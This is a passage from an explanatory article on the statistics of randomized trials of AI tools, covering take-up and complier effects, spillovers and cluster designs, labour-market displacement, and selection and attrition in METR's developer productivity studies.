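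If the standard deviation of output between people is 30, a trial needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 6 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the gap of 1.2, which is one-fifth as large, requires about 19,600, or 25 times as many. In the simplest form of the formula that Imbens and Angrist derived, the variance of the ratio is likewise inversely proportional to the square of the first stage.

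Even a modest rise in take-up can therefore greatly reduce the sample a trial needs. Raising the first stage from 0.1 to 0.2, which an organizer might achieve with a few reminders, cuts the required sample by three-quarters. Organizers can also ask applicants to install the software and set up an account before the draw, so that people who would never have used it drop out first. The trial then measures the effect on a more motivated group, but needs far fewer people.

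### AI use in the control group

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted AI studies with clinical trials, in which patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. In an AI trial, someone in the control group may need only a phone to use AI. If the control group is allowed to search the internet, its members can open a chatbot as easily as any other website.

It is hard to measure how many people in a control group use AI anyway. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, 31% of the control group left the experiment's web page during the task, but so did 19% of the treatment group, so leaving the page was weak evidence of outside AI use. The researchers found direct evidence of AI use for 6% of the control group. They suspected another 7% because these people had left the page and their word count had then jumped as abruptly as it did for people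 who used the assistant.

Any error in such an estimate carries over into the complier effect. With 84% of the treatment group and 13% of the control group using AI, the first stage is 0.71 and the complier effect is 1.4 times the intention-to-treat effect. If the true share in the control group were 30%, because some people had retyped answers from their phones, the first stage would be 0.54 and the multiplier almost 1.9. The intention-to-treat effect doesn't depend on detecting who used AI, but it is smaller than it would have been if the control group had used none, so the researchers describe it as conservative.

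Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested remedies such as lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, and rewarding people for following the rules. They also proposed an "amnesty" after the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty so that researchers could exclude their data. But in the worked example, excluding the losers who used AI would remove every always-user from the control group and none from the treatment group. The remaining losers would average 100 and the winners 110, and the difference of 10 would be neither the intention-to-treat effect nor the complier effect. Researchers would do better to keep these people in the comparison and use their admissions to calculate the first stage.

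### Three experiments with GitHub Copilot

Noncompliance affected the results of one of the largest sets of workplace AI trials. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments with GitHub Copilot that Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had run to help decide whether to adopt the tool. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot mainly suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed.

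| | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Random assignment | 50.4% to treatment, some individually and some by team | 61.3% to treatment, individually | Invitation dates, by team |
| Longest delay for those without access | About 7 months | About 5 months | About 6 weeks |
| Encouragement | Emails | Emails, optional training and nudges from managers | None |
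| Effect of use on completed tasks (standard error) | +27.4% (12.9) | +17.9% (18.7) | +54.0% (42.6) |

Completed tasks were measured by the number of pull requests. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up for Copilot in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, five months into the trial, and within two weeks take-up reached 42.5%. By then Copilot was becoming well known and developers in the control group were asking for it, so Microsoft ended the trial early, in April. The two groups' use of Copilot therefore differed substantially for only a few weeks. At Accenture, where managers encouraged their teams to use Copilot, take-up passed 60% within a couple of months.

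Most developers in the control groups did not use Copilot. According to the published version's online appendix, Cui and colleagues found that ten people in Microsoft's control group and one in Accenture's had adopted it early, and they kept these people in the analysis. At the manufacturer, they dropped 24 people who had used Copilot before their invitation. Dropping early users can cause bias, but these 24 were fewer than 1% of the developers.

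Cui and colleagues estimated the complier effect, giving more weight to weeks when adoption differed more between the groups. They counted a developer as a user from the first time she tried Copilot, even if she later stopped. Across the three companies combined, they found that use raised completed tasks by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. The published version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* reports the same figure for 4,867 developers. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%, so the data are compatible with either a small gain or a very large one.

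The combined figure gives more weight to more precise estimates. The manufacturer supplied 62% of the developers, but judging by the standard errors, its trial received only about 6% of the weight. Its thousands of extra participants added little precision because some teams got Copilot only a few weeks before others. Microsoft's trial received nearly two-thirds of the weight.

Offering Copilot had a much smaller effect than using it. Cui and colleagues report in the appendix that, in the months before the control groups gained access, developers at Microsoft and Accenture who had the offer completed 4.66% more tasks than those who didn't. The standard error was 3.56 points, so the true effect could easily have been zero. At Microsoft, the offer effect in this period was 3.9% and the matching complier effect was 22.2%, which implies an average first stage (the offer's effect on use) of only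 0.18. At Accenture, the first stage was about 0.5. A manager who expected the headline 26% increase from buying everybody a licence would have expected more than five times the offer's estimated effect in those months.

Cui and colleagues argue that the complier effect may be the better guide for managers because adoption was rising fast. By January 2024, 75.6% of Microsoft's original treatment group had tried Copilot. This argument depends on the assumption, which the trial can't confirm, that people who adopted the tool late or only after several reminders gain as much as early adopters.

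The compliers may also have differed between companies. A Microsoft developer who signed up after an email probably expected Copilot to help her, while one at Accenture may have signed up to please a manager. Cui and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for the larger estimate at Microsoft, although three companies are too few to test it. Even with the same tool and population, a different kind of offer can produce different compliers and so change the complier effect.

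The researchers also made difference-in-differences estimates, which don't rely only on the random offer. They estimated an increase of 7.6% at Microsoft and 52.7% at Accenture, compared with 27.4% and 17.9% in the experimental analysis. Correcting for self-selection thus raised the Microsoft estimate and lowered the Accenture estimate, though both experimental figures are imprecise.

Other outcomes were mixed. Code updates rose by 13.6% (standard error 10) and compilations by 38.4% (standard error 12.6). At Accenture, the share of successful compilations fell by 17.4%, which could mean that developers were accepting Copilot's suggestions and running them to see what broke. Microsoft's data show no such decline. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. Their higher adoption alone would produce a larger intention-to-treat effect, even if using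 the tool helped everyone equally.

Accenture abandoned an earlier trial in April 2023 after layoffs removed 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect on completed tasks was −39%, with a standard error of 37. Until that October, nobody had recorded whether the control group was using Copilot, so Cui and colleagues had to assume it wasn't, and they left the trial out of the main result. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21.3%, with a standard error of 9.9.

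### Little use, and use for show

Schools have had even more trouble than Microsoft in getting people to use AI. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 American pupils in their first five years of school. The schools set aside time for pupils to use it in two 30-minute sessions a week. Among those assigned to work on their own, about 39% in one district and 47% in the other never logged on. The provider said pupils needed at least 30 minutes a week to improve, but average use was roughly two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second.

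Every pupil in these trials had the AI tutor, and chance decided who also got a human tutor, whose job was to encourage pupils and solve technical problems rather than to teach. This support added between one and four minutes of use a week and did not improve reading. Treating the human tutor as an encouragement and calculating the effect of AI use from the extra minutes would be unreliable. The first stage is tiny, and the exclusion restriction is doubtful because an adult who builds rapport with a child may affect the child's reading in other ways. The trials show that this kind of access led to very little use, but not whether the AI tutor works for a child who uses it as intended.

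An employer can require people to use a tool, but this makes the usage figures hard to trust. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine for repeated ones. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once.

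The query logs suggest that employees sent many of these queries only to meet the quota. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and only 5% sent more than 220. Activity surged toward the end of the month. About 31% of the queries repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work. A researcher who measured the first stage by counting queries, or people who met the quota, would have wrongly concluded that adoption was very successful.

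In July the company halved the quota, but its branches adopted the change at different times, and 15 kept the old quota until the end of the year. Gong and colleagues used these differences to estimate that the lower quota reduced queries by about 29 per employee a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 90% of the fall. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because employees spent less time making up questions for the chatbot.

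The order in which branches relaxed the quota wasn't random. It depended on how local personnel departments read an ambiguous memo, and a department that relaxed the quota early may have been better run in other ways. Gong and colleagues found that early and late branches had similar staff and similar earlier trends, which eases this concern. The sales result is less certain than the one for queries, since it comes from only eight branches and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%. It also concerns the size of a quota rather than access to AI. Still, it suggests that a trial that forces winners to use a tool may measure the burden of being forced as well as the tool's benefit.

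### Which number answers which question

An employer deciding whether to buy licences needs the intention-to-treat effect, as long as its staff will use the tool about as much as the people in the trial did. This effect includes people who ignore the tool, as some staff will when a company provides it. *Choose Your Agent*, which studies negotiators in groups of three, states that if the treatment is having an AI helper available, a group whose members ignore the helper has still received the treatment. The complier effect is useful for deciding, for example, whether to spend money persuading reluctant staff to use a tool they already have, but only if those staff resemble the people whom the trial's offer persuaded.

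When an AI company decides whether to release a model, it decides whether people have access, not whether they use it, so the intention-to-treat effect is the natural starting point. The trial's control group should have whatever people would have if the company held the model back, including rival chatbots. But an average over all participants can hide a large effect on a few of them, and those few may be the ones who matter for dangerous uses.

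Somebody determined to cause harm would probably seek out AI help whether or not anyone offered it. In the worked example this person is an always-user, and the complier effect of 12 does not measure what always-users gain. They produce 120 in both groups, so they cancel out of the comparison. Without AI they might have produced 119 or 20. *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Theory and Practice* calls extrapolating from the complier effect to a whole population "inherently speculative". Imbens uses a flu vaccination trial to show how wide the uncertainty can be. Randomly chosen doctors received letters encouraging them to vaccinate their patients, and only 12% of the patients were compliers. Without further assumptions, the data were consistent with vaccinating everybody cutting flu-related hospital visits by 24 percentage points or raising them by 64.

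To measure what always-users gain, researchers have to keep AI away from some of them. The organizers of a wet-lab biology trial tried to do this by restricting the control group's internet access. A trial could include both an open control group and a blocked one. Suppose the open group in the worked example averages 104, as before, and the blocked group averages 98. Only the always-users, who make up 20% of each group, differ in their AI use between the two. If blocking has no other effect, they gain 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 from AI, two and a half times the complier effect. That figure would still describe volunteers who habitually use chatbots, and researchers would need separate evidence that someone planning an attack gains as much.

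## Effects that spread from people with access to people without

Other people's use of AI can change the control group's results even if nobody in that group opens an AI tool. A programmer who lost the lottery may copy a winner's code or ask the winner to use the assistant to fix a bug. A colleague with AI may call the best customers before a salesperson who lost the lottery does. Researchers call such effects spillovers, or interference.

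The potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) are well defined only if a person's result doesn't depend on who else has access. This is the no-interference assumption, and a fair draw doesn't guarantee it. Without it, a programmer in a company of 100 programmers could have a different result for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways the lottery could turn out.

The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw the greatest risk of spillover in close groups such as classes, laboratories and workplaces, where people naturally swap information. Companies often encourage this. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (2025), an interview study of how developers take up AI tools, recommends that each team have one or two AI "champions" who spend 10% of their time helping colleagues, as well as a wiki of examples and weekly demonstrations. During a trial, these measures would spread the benefits of AI to the control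 group. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), firms assigned AI licences to individual workers by lottery, and some firms took all their participants from one department, so workers with and without licences may well have worked side by side.

### Which way the error runs

Suppose two offices each give AI to half their staff by lottery. The programmers in the first office share what they learn. The salespeople in the second compete for a fixed number of customers.

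| | Weekly average if nobody has AI | Winners | Losers | Apparent uplift | Change in office average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers (tasks) | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Salespeople (sales) | 10 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose programmers who win access to an AI tool in a lottery complete one more task a week, and their tips help each programmer who lost complete half a task more. Comparing winners with losers would then show only half of the winners' gain. If the tips helped losers as much as the tool helped winners, the comparison would show no gain at all.

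In the sales office, each winner takes one sale a week from a loser. The comparison gives an uplift of two sales, which is twice what the winners gained, and the office as a whole sells no more than before. In general:

apparent uplift = effect on winners − effect on losers

Giving some workers AI can affect both them and their colleagues in the control group, compared with an office where nobody has AI. If the lottery winners share what they learn, the control group improves too, and comparing the two groups understates uplift. Competition from the winners can instead hurt the control group, which makes the comparison overstate uplift. A programmer in the control group may pick up useful prompts from a winner but also lose time reviewing the extra code that the winner submits, and the comparison can't separate the benefit from the harm.

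### Randomizing whole teams

Researchers usually address this spread with cluster randomization, which assigns access to whole teams or offices instead of individuals. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to match the unit of randomization to the way effects spread. If programmers share tips within their team but rarely outside it, the company should randomize access by team.

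Cluster randomization requires more participants. People in one team share a manager, a project and a set of habits, so their results tend to be alike, and a second member adds less information than a stranger would. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this likeness as the share of all variation in results that lies between teams rather than within them. Compared with a trial that randomizes individuals, a trial that randomizes teams of m people needs a sample larger by this factor:

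1 + (m − 1)ρ

For teams of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. A trial that needed 780 individuals would need about 1,520 people, or 76 teams.

The factor is the variance of the average result in a team of m people, divided by the variance of the average for m unrelated people. If individual results have variance σ², the first is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m and the second is σ²/m, so the ratio is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Adding members to a team shrinks only the (1 − ρ)σ²/m term, so with a ρ of 0.05 even a very large office gives no more precision than 20 unrelated people (1/ρ). If the company randomized offices of 200 instead of teams of 20, the trial would need about 8,500 people.

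Accepting this penalty can still require fewer people than ignoring the problem. If sharing halves the gap between winners and losers, a trial that randomizes individuals needs four times as many people to detect it, or about 3,100 instead of 780. Even with the larger sample, its estimate would be half the true effect.

*Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative teamwork, recruited 450 students at a Chinese university, but they formed only 150 teams, with 30 in each condition. With so few teams, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations between two conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. By chance, the teams with AI throughout the process also scored lower on emotional stability than the control teams. Adjusting for this and nine other traits did not reduce the estimated effect of AI.

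Researchers can sometimes keep individual randomization by making sure participants never meet. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested recruiting people from scattered places and scheduling the two groups at different times. The interviewees also saw a trade-off with realism. A short, tightly controlled study limits spillovers, but researchers may learn little from it about how people use AI over months in a real workplace.

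### Randomizing the share of people with access

When a trial gives AI to whole teams, researchers can't tell how much of a team's gain comes from each member's own use and how much from colleagues' use. They can separate the two with a two-stage design, in which they first randomly choose the share of people in each place who will get access, for example 0%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly choose the people. Hudgens and Halloran worked out the statistics of this design in 2008. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, traces serious study of the subject to their paper and a handful of others.

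Vaccines are the classic case, because a vaccinated person also protects the neighbours. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes four effects that Hudgens and Halloran defined, and the two offices above can illustrate them:

- The direct effect compares people with and without access in the same place. It is 0.5 tasks for the programmers and 2 sales for the salespeople.
- The indirect effect compares people without access in that place with people in a place where nobody has access. It is 0.5 tasks and −1 sale.
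- The total effect is the sum of the two, or what a winner gains compared with someone in a place without AI. It is 1 task and 1 sale.
- The overall effect compares the average for everyone in the two places. It is 0.75 tasks and 0 sales.

An ordinary lottery within one office measures only the direct effect. A manager who wants to know whether AI will raise the office's output needs the overall effect.

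The design assumes that effects spread within places but not between them, which statisticians call partial interference. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras that randomized what share of households to treat in each village and then which households to treat, also assumed that the share mattered but not which households were in it. That second assumption seems doubtful for AI at work, because a licence for the colleague whom everybody asks for help may affect more people than ten licences for staff who work alone.

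### When one jobseeker's gain is another's loss

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012 working paper, published in a journal in 2013) reports a two-stage randomized experiment in France on whether helping some jobseekers harms others. The help was intensive job-search support from private agencies for graduates under 30 who had spent at least six months without adequate work. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to offer the help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of their eligible jobseekers, with one area at each level. They then randomly chose which individuals would be offered it.

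The main analysis covered people who had no job at the start. After eight months, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than neighbours who weren't offered it. The programme would have looked successful in an ordinary trial, which would have compared only these two groups. But the neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas without the programme. Compared with those areas, an offer of help raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

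The offer had so little effect partly because many people turned it down. About 43% of those with an offer enrolled, and their chances rose by an estimated 3.6 points. The other 57% got no extra help but faced the same tougher competition as their neighbours, which lowered their chances by about 2.1 points. Averaged across everyone with an offer, the gain was roughly 0.4 points.

When Crépon and colleagues compared people who enrolled with their neighbours, the programme appeared to bring a stable job to 57 of every 1,000 enrollees. Comparing enrollees with people in areas without the programme lowers that estimate to 36. The areas with the programme also had about 2,300 untreated jobseekers for every 1,000 enrollees, and the programme kept an estimated 48 of them from getting a job. This implies a net loss of 12 jobs. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the loss itself too seriously,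 because the margin of error includes zero, but the data are consistent with no net gain.

The evidence for displacement is weaker than these figures make it look. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10% level. It appeared among men but not among women, and the researchers had no firm explanation. Displacement should also cause larger losses in areas that offered help to more people, but the losses did not clearly grow. One reason may be that eligible graduates made up only 19% of young jobseekers on average, so raising the share of graduates offered help from 25% to 75% changed the share among all young jobseekers by less than ten points. Because most young jobseekers were outside the study, some of those displaced may have been people nobody surveyed.

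The differences between labour markets are more persuasive. J-PAL, a research network to which Crépon and colleagues belong, reports that neighbours in the most competitive markets lost 7.7 points. Crépon and colleagues found no significant loss elsewhere. One would expect this pattern if jobseekers were competing for a limited number of vacancies. After 12 months, people with an offer were no more likely to have a job than their neighbours, so the programme had mainly helped some people find work a few months sooner.

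### Algorithmic help with résumés

Software that improves job applications could displace people in the same way. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, ran an experiment with 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. A randomly chosen half got writing software for their profiles, which serve as résumés on the platform. It underlined mistakes and suggested corrections, but it couldn't draft text from a prompt as a chatbot can.

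The treatment group's résumés contained 5% fewer errors. Among the 194,700 people who completed a profile and gained the platform's approval, 3.09% of the control group and 3.34% of the treatment group found work in their first month, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval: 3% to 13%). Treated people who found work also earned 10% more per hour. They hadn't asked for higher pay, so Wiles and colleagues think employers were choosing different workers.

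Employers were about equally satisfied with both groups, privately rating them 8.56 and 8.63 out of 10. Wiles and colleagues conclude that good writing helps employers see who is suitable. If employers had instead relied on good writing as a sign of ability, software that let weaker workers imitate it should have led to disappointing hires.

The 8% increase amounts to roughly 240 extra hires in the treatment group, and its meaning depends on where those jobs came from. If they would otherwise have gone to the control group, the control group's hiring rate was artificially low and the true gain was about half as large. If they would have gone to established freelancers, the 8% is right for the people who had the software, but other workers lost the same number of jobs. If clearer résumés led employers to fill posts they would have left empty, no other workers lost jobs. Wiles and colleagues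 say their study can't measure crowding out, but they expect it to be small because newcomers compete with established workers on the platform.

The experiment also can't show what would happen if every applicant had the software. If the number of vacancies is fixed and the software only moves its users ahead of other applicants, giving it to everyone creates no jobs, and anyone who declines to use it falls behind. If clear writing helps employers choose well, some benefit remains when everyone has the software, but some workers could still lose. In Wiles and colleagues' theoretical model, only able workers can produce a résumé that proves their ability, and some of them don't because writing takes effort. When software makes writing easier, more of them do, so employers expect less of workers whose résumés are still unclear and pay them less. A chatbot that made weak applicants look strong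 would violate the model's main assumption, and employers might stop trusting résumés.

The French areas that offered help to every eligible graduate provide limited evidence on universal access. Stable employment among jobless graduates there was 2 percentage points higher than in areas without the programme, but the standard error was 1.4 points. The result is therefore consistent with both no gain and a gain larger than an ordinary trial would have found. A job platform could get better evidence by randomly choosing job categories in which none, half or all of the applicants get an AI tool, and counting total hires in each category. Economy-wide employment figures include displacement, but the occupations AI affects aren't chosen at random.

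In workplace trials, the share of people with AI often varies for reasons other than chance. The firms in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* each chose the number of licences that would be allocated by lottery, so comparing firms with many licences to firms with few would bring back selection bias. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) varied the adoption rate after the fact. It mixed work made with AI and work made without it in different proportions, and measured how diverse each collection was. As a check, other participants decided for themselves whether to accept AI help. At the same adoption rates, the mixed collections were about as diverse as the ones these participants produced, although quality and effort matched less closely. Mixing is an easy way to study a collection of separate works, but it can't show how people learn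 from one another or compete for the same job, because the people whose work is mixed never interact.

### Shared weapons and shared defences

A misuse trial that compares people working separately can miss most of the harm. Suppose AI access raises the share of people who can build a working hacking tool from 1% to 2%, which adds one toolmaker among 100 people with access. If that person passes the tool to 50 others who couldn't have built it, access has produced 51 new attackers, 50 of whom didn't need AI themselves. Letting participants share their work would make the trial more realistic but could make its result more misleading, because the control group would get the tool too. The difference between the groups could then disappear when the harm was greatest.

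The size of this effect depends on how easily people can pass on what they have made or learned. Software takes almost no effort to copy, while hands-on laboratory skill usually takes practice to learn, so people with AI can probably share what they gain more easily in hacking than in biology.

An individual trial can also overstate the danger, because AI may help defenders too. A model that helps an intruder find a flaw in a program can help the program's maintainers find it first, and their fix protects every user who installs it, whether or not that user has access to AI. A trial in which participants attack a fixed target doesn't measure this protection.

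Researchers could account for defenders by randomizing AI access on both sides of a simulated network. Suppose attackers succeed in 20% of attempts when neither side has AI, in 35% when only the attackers have it, and in 18% when both do. A trial that gave AI only to attackers would show their success rate rising by 15 percentage points, although giving it to both sides would lower the rate by 2 points. The 2-point drop would apply only where real defenders used AI as diligently as those in the trial. A small organization that takes months to install security fixes would face attackers with AI long before it benefited from better defences.

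## Who takes part, what they withhold and who drops out

A randomized study covers only the people who enter it and the results they supply. Even a perfect random draw can produce a misleading estimate if people who rely on AI stay away, or if people without AI give up halfway. METR had both problems in its trials with developers who maintain open-source software.

### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor,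 a code editor with a built-in assistant, running the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

Some tasks took minutes and others many hours, so a few long ones could dominate a simple average. The researchers therefore analysed the logarithm of the time, which turns percentage changes into differences. In outline, their regression was:

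log(time taken) = a + b × (1 with AI allowed, 0 without) + c × log(forecast time without AI) + chance error

The forecast term corrects for chance differences in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, partly because the coin tosses had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. Developers made their forecasts before the toss, so the assignment can't have influenced them. With this correction, b is 0.174. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1, so tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

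This now-dated result describes developers who knew their code extremely well and were using early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that better models might soon reverse it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and when allowed to use AI, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The slowdown seemed larger on the kinds of task they already knew best.

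The finding about the developers' beliefs has held up better. Before starting, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, when it had added 19%, an error of 39 percentage points. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists. The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take tracked the real times reasonably well, with a correlation of about 0.6. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

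Such errors may explain how an optional tool could slow people down, since people who think a tool is helping have no reason to stop using it. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR called the overestimation a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the measured effect almost reaches zero but is far from a 20% time saving.

### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, again randomizing each task by coin toss. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. Pay fell to $50 an hour.

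| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The difference between the first two rows is weak evidence of a year of progress in AI, because six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second row and both late-2025 intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it based this mainly on conversations with them.

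The main problem was that developers had come to depend on AI agents, which can write and test code with little supervision. More of them refused to join a trial that would take AI away for half of their work. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Some abandoned tasks after the coin toss had assigned them to be done without AI. METR suspects that the lower pay made these problems worse.

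### Selection before the coin toss

Developers who refuse to join or withhold a task do so before assignment. The remaining tasks are still assigned at random, so the trial correctly measures the effect on those tasks. The result may not hold for everything developers do.

Suppose developers withhold 30% of their tasks, all tasks are equally long, and AI would halve the time for the withheld ones but cut the rest by only 10%. The trial finds a cut of 10%. The average over all tasks is

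0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%

If the withheld tasks took twice as long as the others, AI would cut the total hours by 28%. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR paid by the hour, so doing such a task by hand would have earned the developer an extra $900, but the developer still avoided them.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. That follows only if the missing tasks and people would have gained more from AI than the ones in the data. Developers held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, but their expectations about AI had been badly wrong in early 2025.

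An outside reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, offers some evidence on whether developers' expectations had improved. TFD estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The forecasts therefore seem to have been somewhat informative, which supports METR's view. However, TFD gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger contrast.

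TFD also tried a rough correction for selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing. It gave missing tasks the extra gain seen on tasks with high expectations, and missing developers the 25% speedup of the person who gained most. This produced a 20% speedup. TFD deliberately chose high figures, and half is probably too high a share. METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, and the share of tasks withheld could be much smaller. The true speedup could still be above 20%, because tasks that fall from 20 hours to two, a 90% cut, may never have entered the data.

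No statistical method can recover tasks that nobody recorded. A future trial could at least ask developers to log every task they withhold and their two forecasts for it. Researchers would then know how many tasks were missing and how much developers expected to gain on them.

### Losses after the coin toss

An abandoned task is a bigger problem because it can bias the comparison. If developers drop their hardest tasks when they can't use AI but finish them when they can, the finished tasks in the two groups are no longer comparable. One developer in the late-2025 trial completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

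Attrition causes bias only if it depends on assignment. Layoffs at Accenture made its abandoned Copilot trial much less precise, but if they were unrelated to assignment, the remaining participants in the two groups were still comparable. In a wet-lab biology trial, by contrast, participants may stop attending because they are stuck, so people with AI could stay longer because it helps them.

In the early-2025 trial, developers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. Random assignment with even odds would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the gap could be due to chance, or developers could have abandoned more tasks without AI. Becker and colleagues judged dropout unlikely to explain the slowdown. Developers who lost no tasks by accident showed a similar slowdown, and the tasks that developers dropped on purpose didn't look unusual.

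When researchers can't rule out such bias, they can calculate how large it could be. In 2009 the economist David Lee published a method for this, now known as Lee bounds. He was studying the effect of job training on wages, which are missing for anyone without a job.

Suppose a coin toss assigns 100 tasks to be done with AI and 100 without, and developers finish 90 of the tasks with AI and 75 of those without. The 75 tasks finished without AI take 2.4 hours on average. Of the 90 finished with AI, 15 take one hour, 60 take two and 15 take six, for an average of 2.5 hours. Based on these averages, AI appears to make work about 4% slower.

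Lee's method assumes that AI never causes a developer to abandon a task that he or she would have finished without it. There are then three kinds of task: 75% that developers finish either way, 15% that they finish only with AI, and 10% that they never finish. Everything finished without AI belongs to the 75%. The 90 tasks finished with AI are a mixture of 75 that developers would have finished anyway and 15 extra ones. The extra share is

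(90% − 75%) ÷ 90% = one sixth

Nobody knows which 15 tasks are the extra ones, so the method tries the two extremes:

| Tasks removed from the AI group | Average time of the other 75 | Compared with 2.4 hours without AI |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 longest | 1.8 hours | 25% faster |
| The 15 shortest | 2.8 hours | 17% slower |

The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 25% saving to a 17% loss, before accounting for chance. Because one group lost 15 more tasks than the other, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If both groups had finished the same share of tasks, there would be nothing to trim and the two bounds would be equal.

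The assumption is plausible for developers who hate working by hand, but it can be wrong. An agent might leave the code so tangled that its user gives up, or someone running several agents might forget one. Even equal completion rates would then not guarantee a fair comparison, because each group could be losing different tasks.

The bounds also apply only to tasks that developers would finish with or without AI. They leave out the 15% that developers finish only with AI, where AI may matter most. Researchers can measure this effect separately by using completion as the outcome. In the example, AI raises the completion rate from 75% to 90%, and no data are missing because every assigned task is either finished or not.

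### Counting hours when agents do the work

Agents also made working time hard to measure. Some developers told METR that they worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose two tasks would each take an hour by hand, and a developer runs agents on both at once, finishes both in an hour, and records an hour for each. The recorded times show no speedup, although the developer did two hours' work in one.

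Another complication is that people with AI choose different work. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI (old tasks), the speedup on the tasks they do now (new tasks), and the increase in the value of what they produce. In its example, an engineer used to spend an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day equally between the two, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

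- The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or +33%.
- The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of 8, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or +50%.

If doing a third more of everything is worth a third more, the value of the engineer's day rises by between 33% and 50%. With AI, the engineer could repeat the old day's work in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of the same mixture. The engineer would choose a different mixture only if it were at least as good, so value rises by at least 33%. Before AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new day's work in eight hours. The old day must therefore have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, so value rises by at most 50%. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, for example, it rises by 41%.

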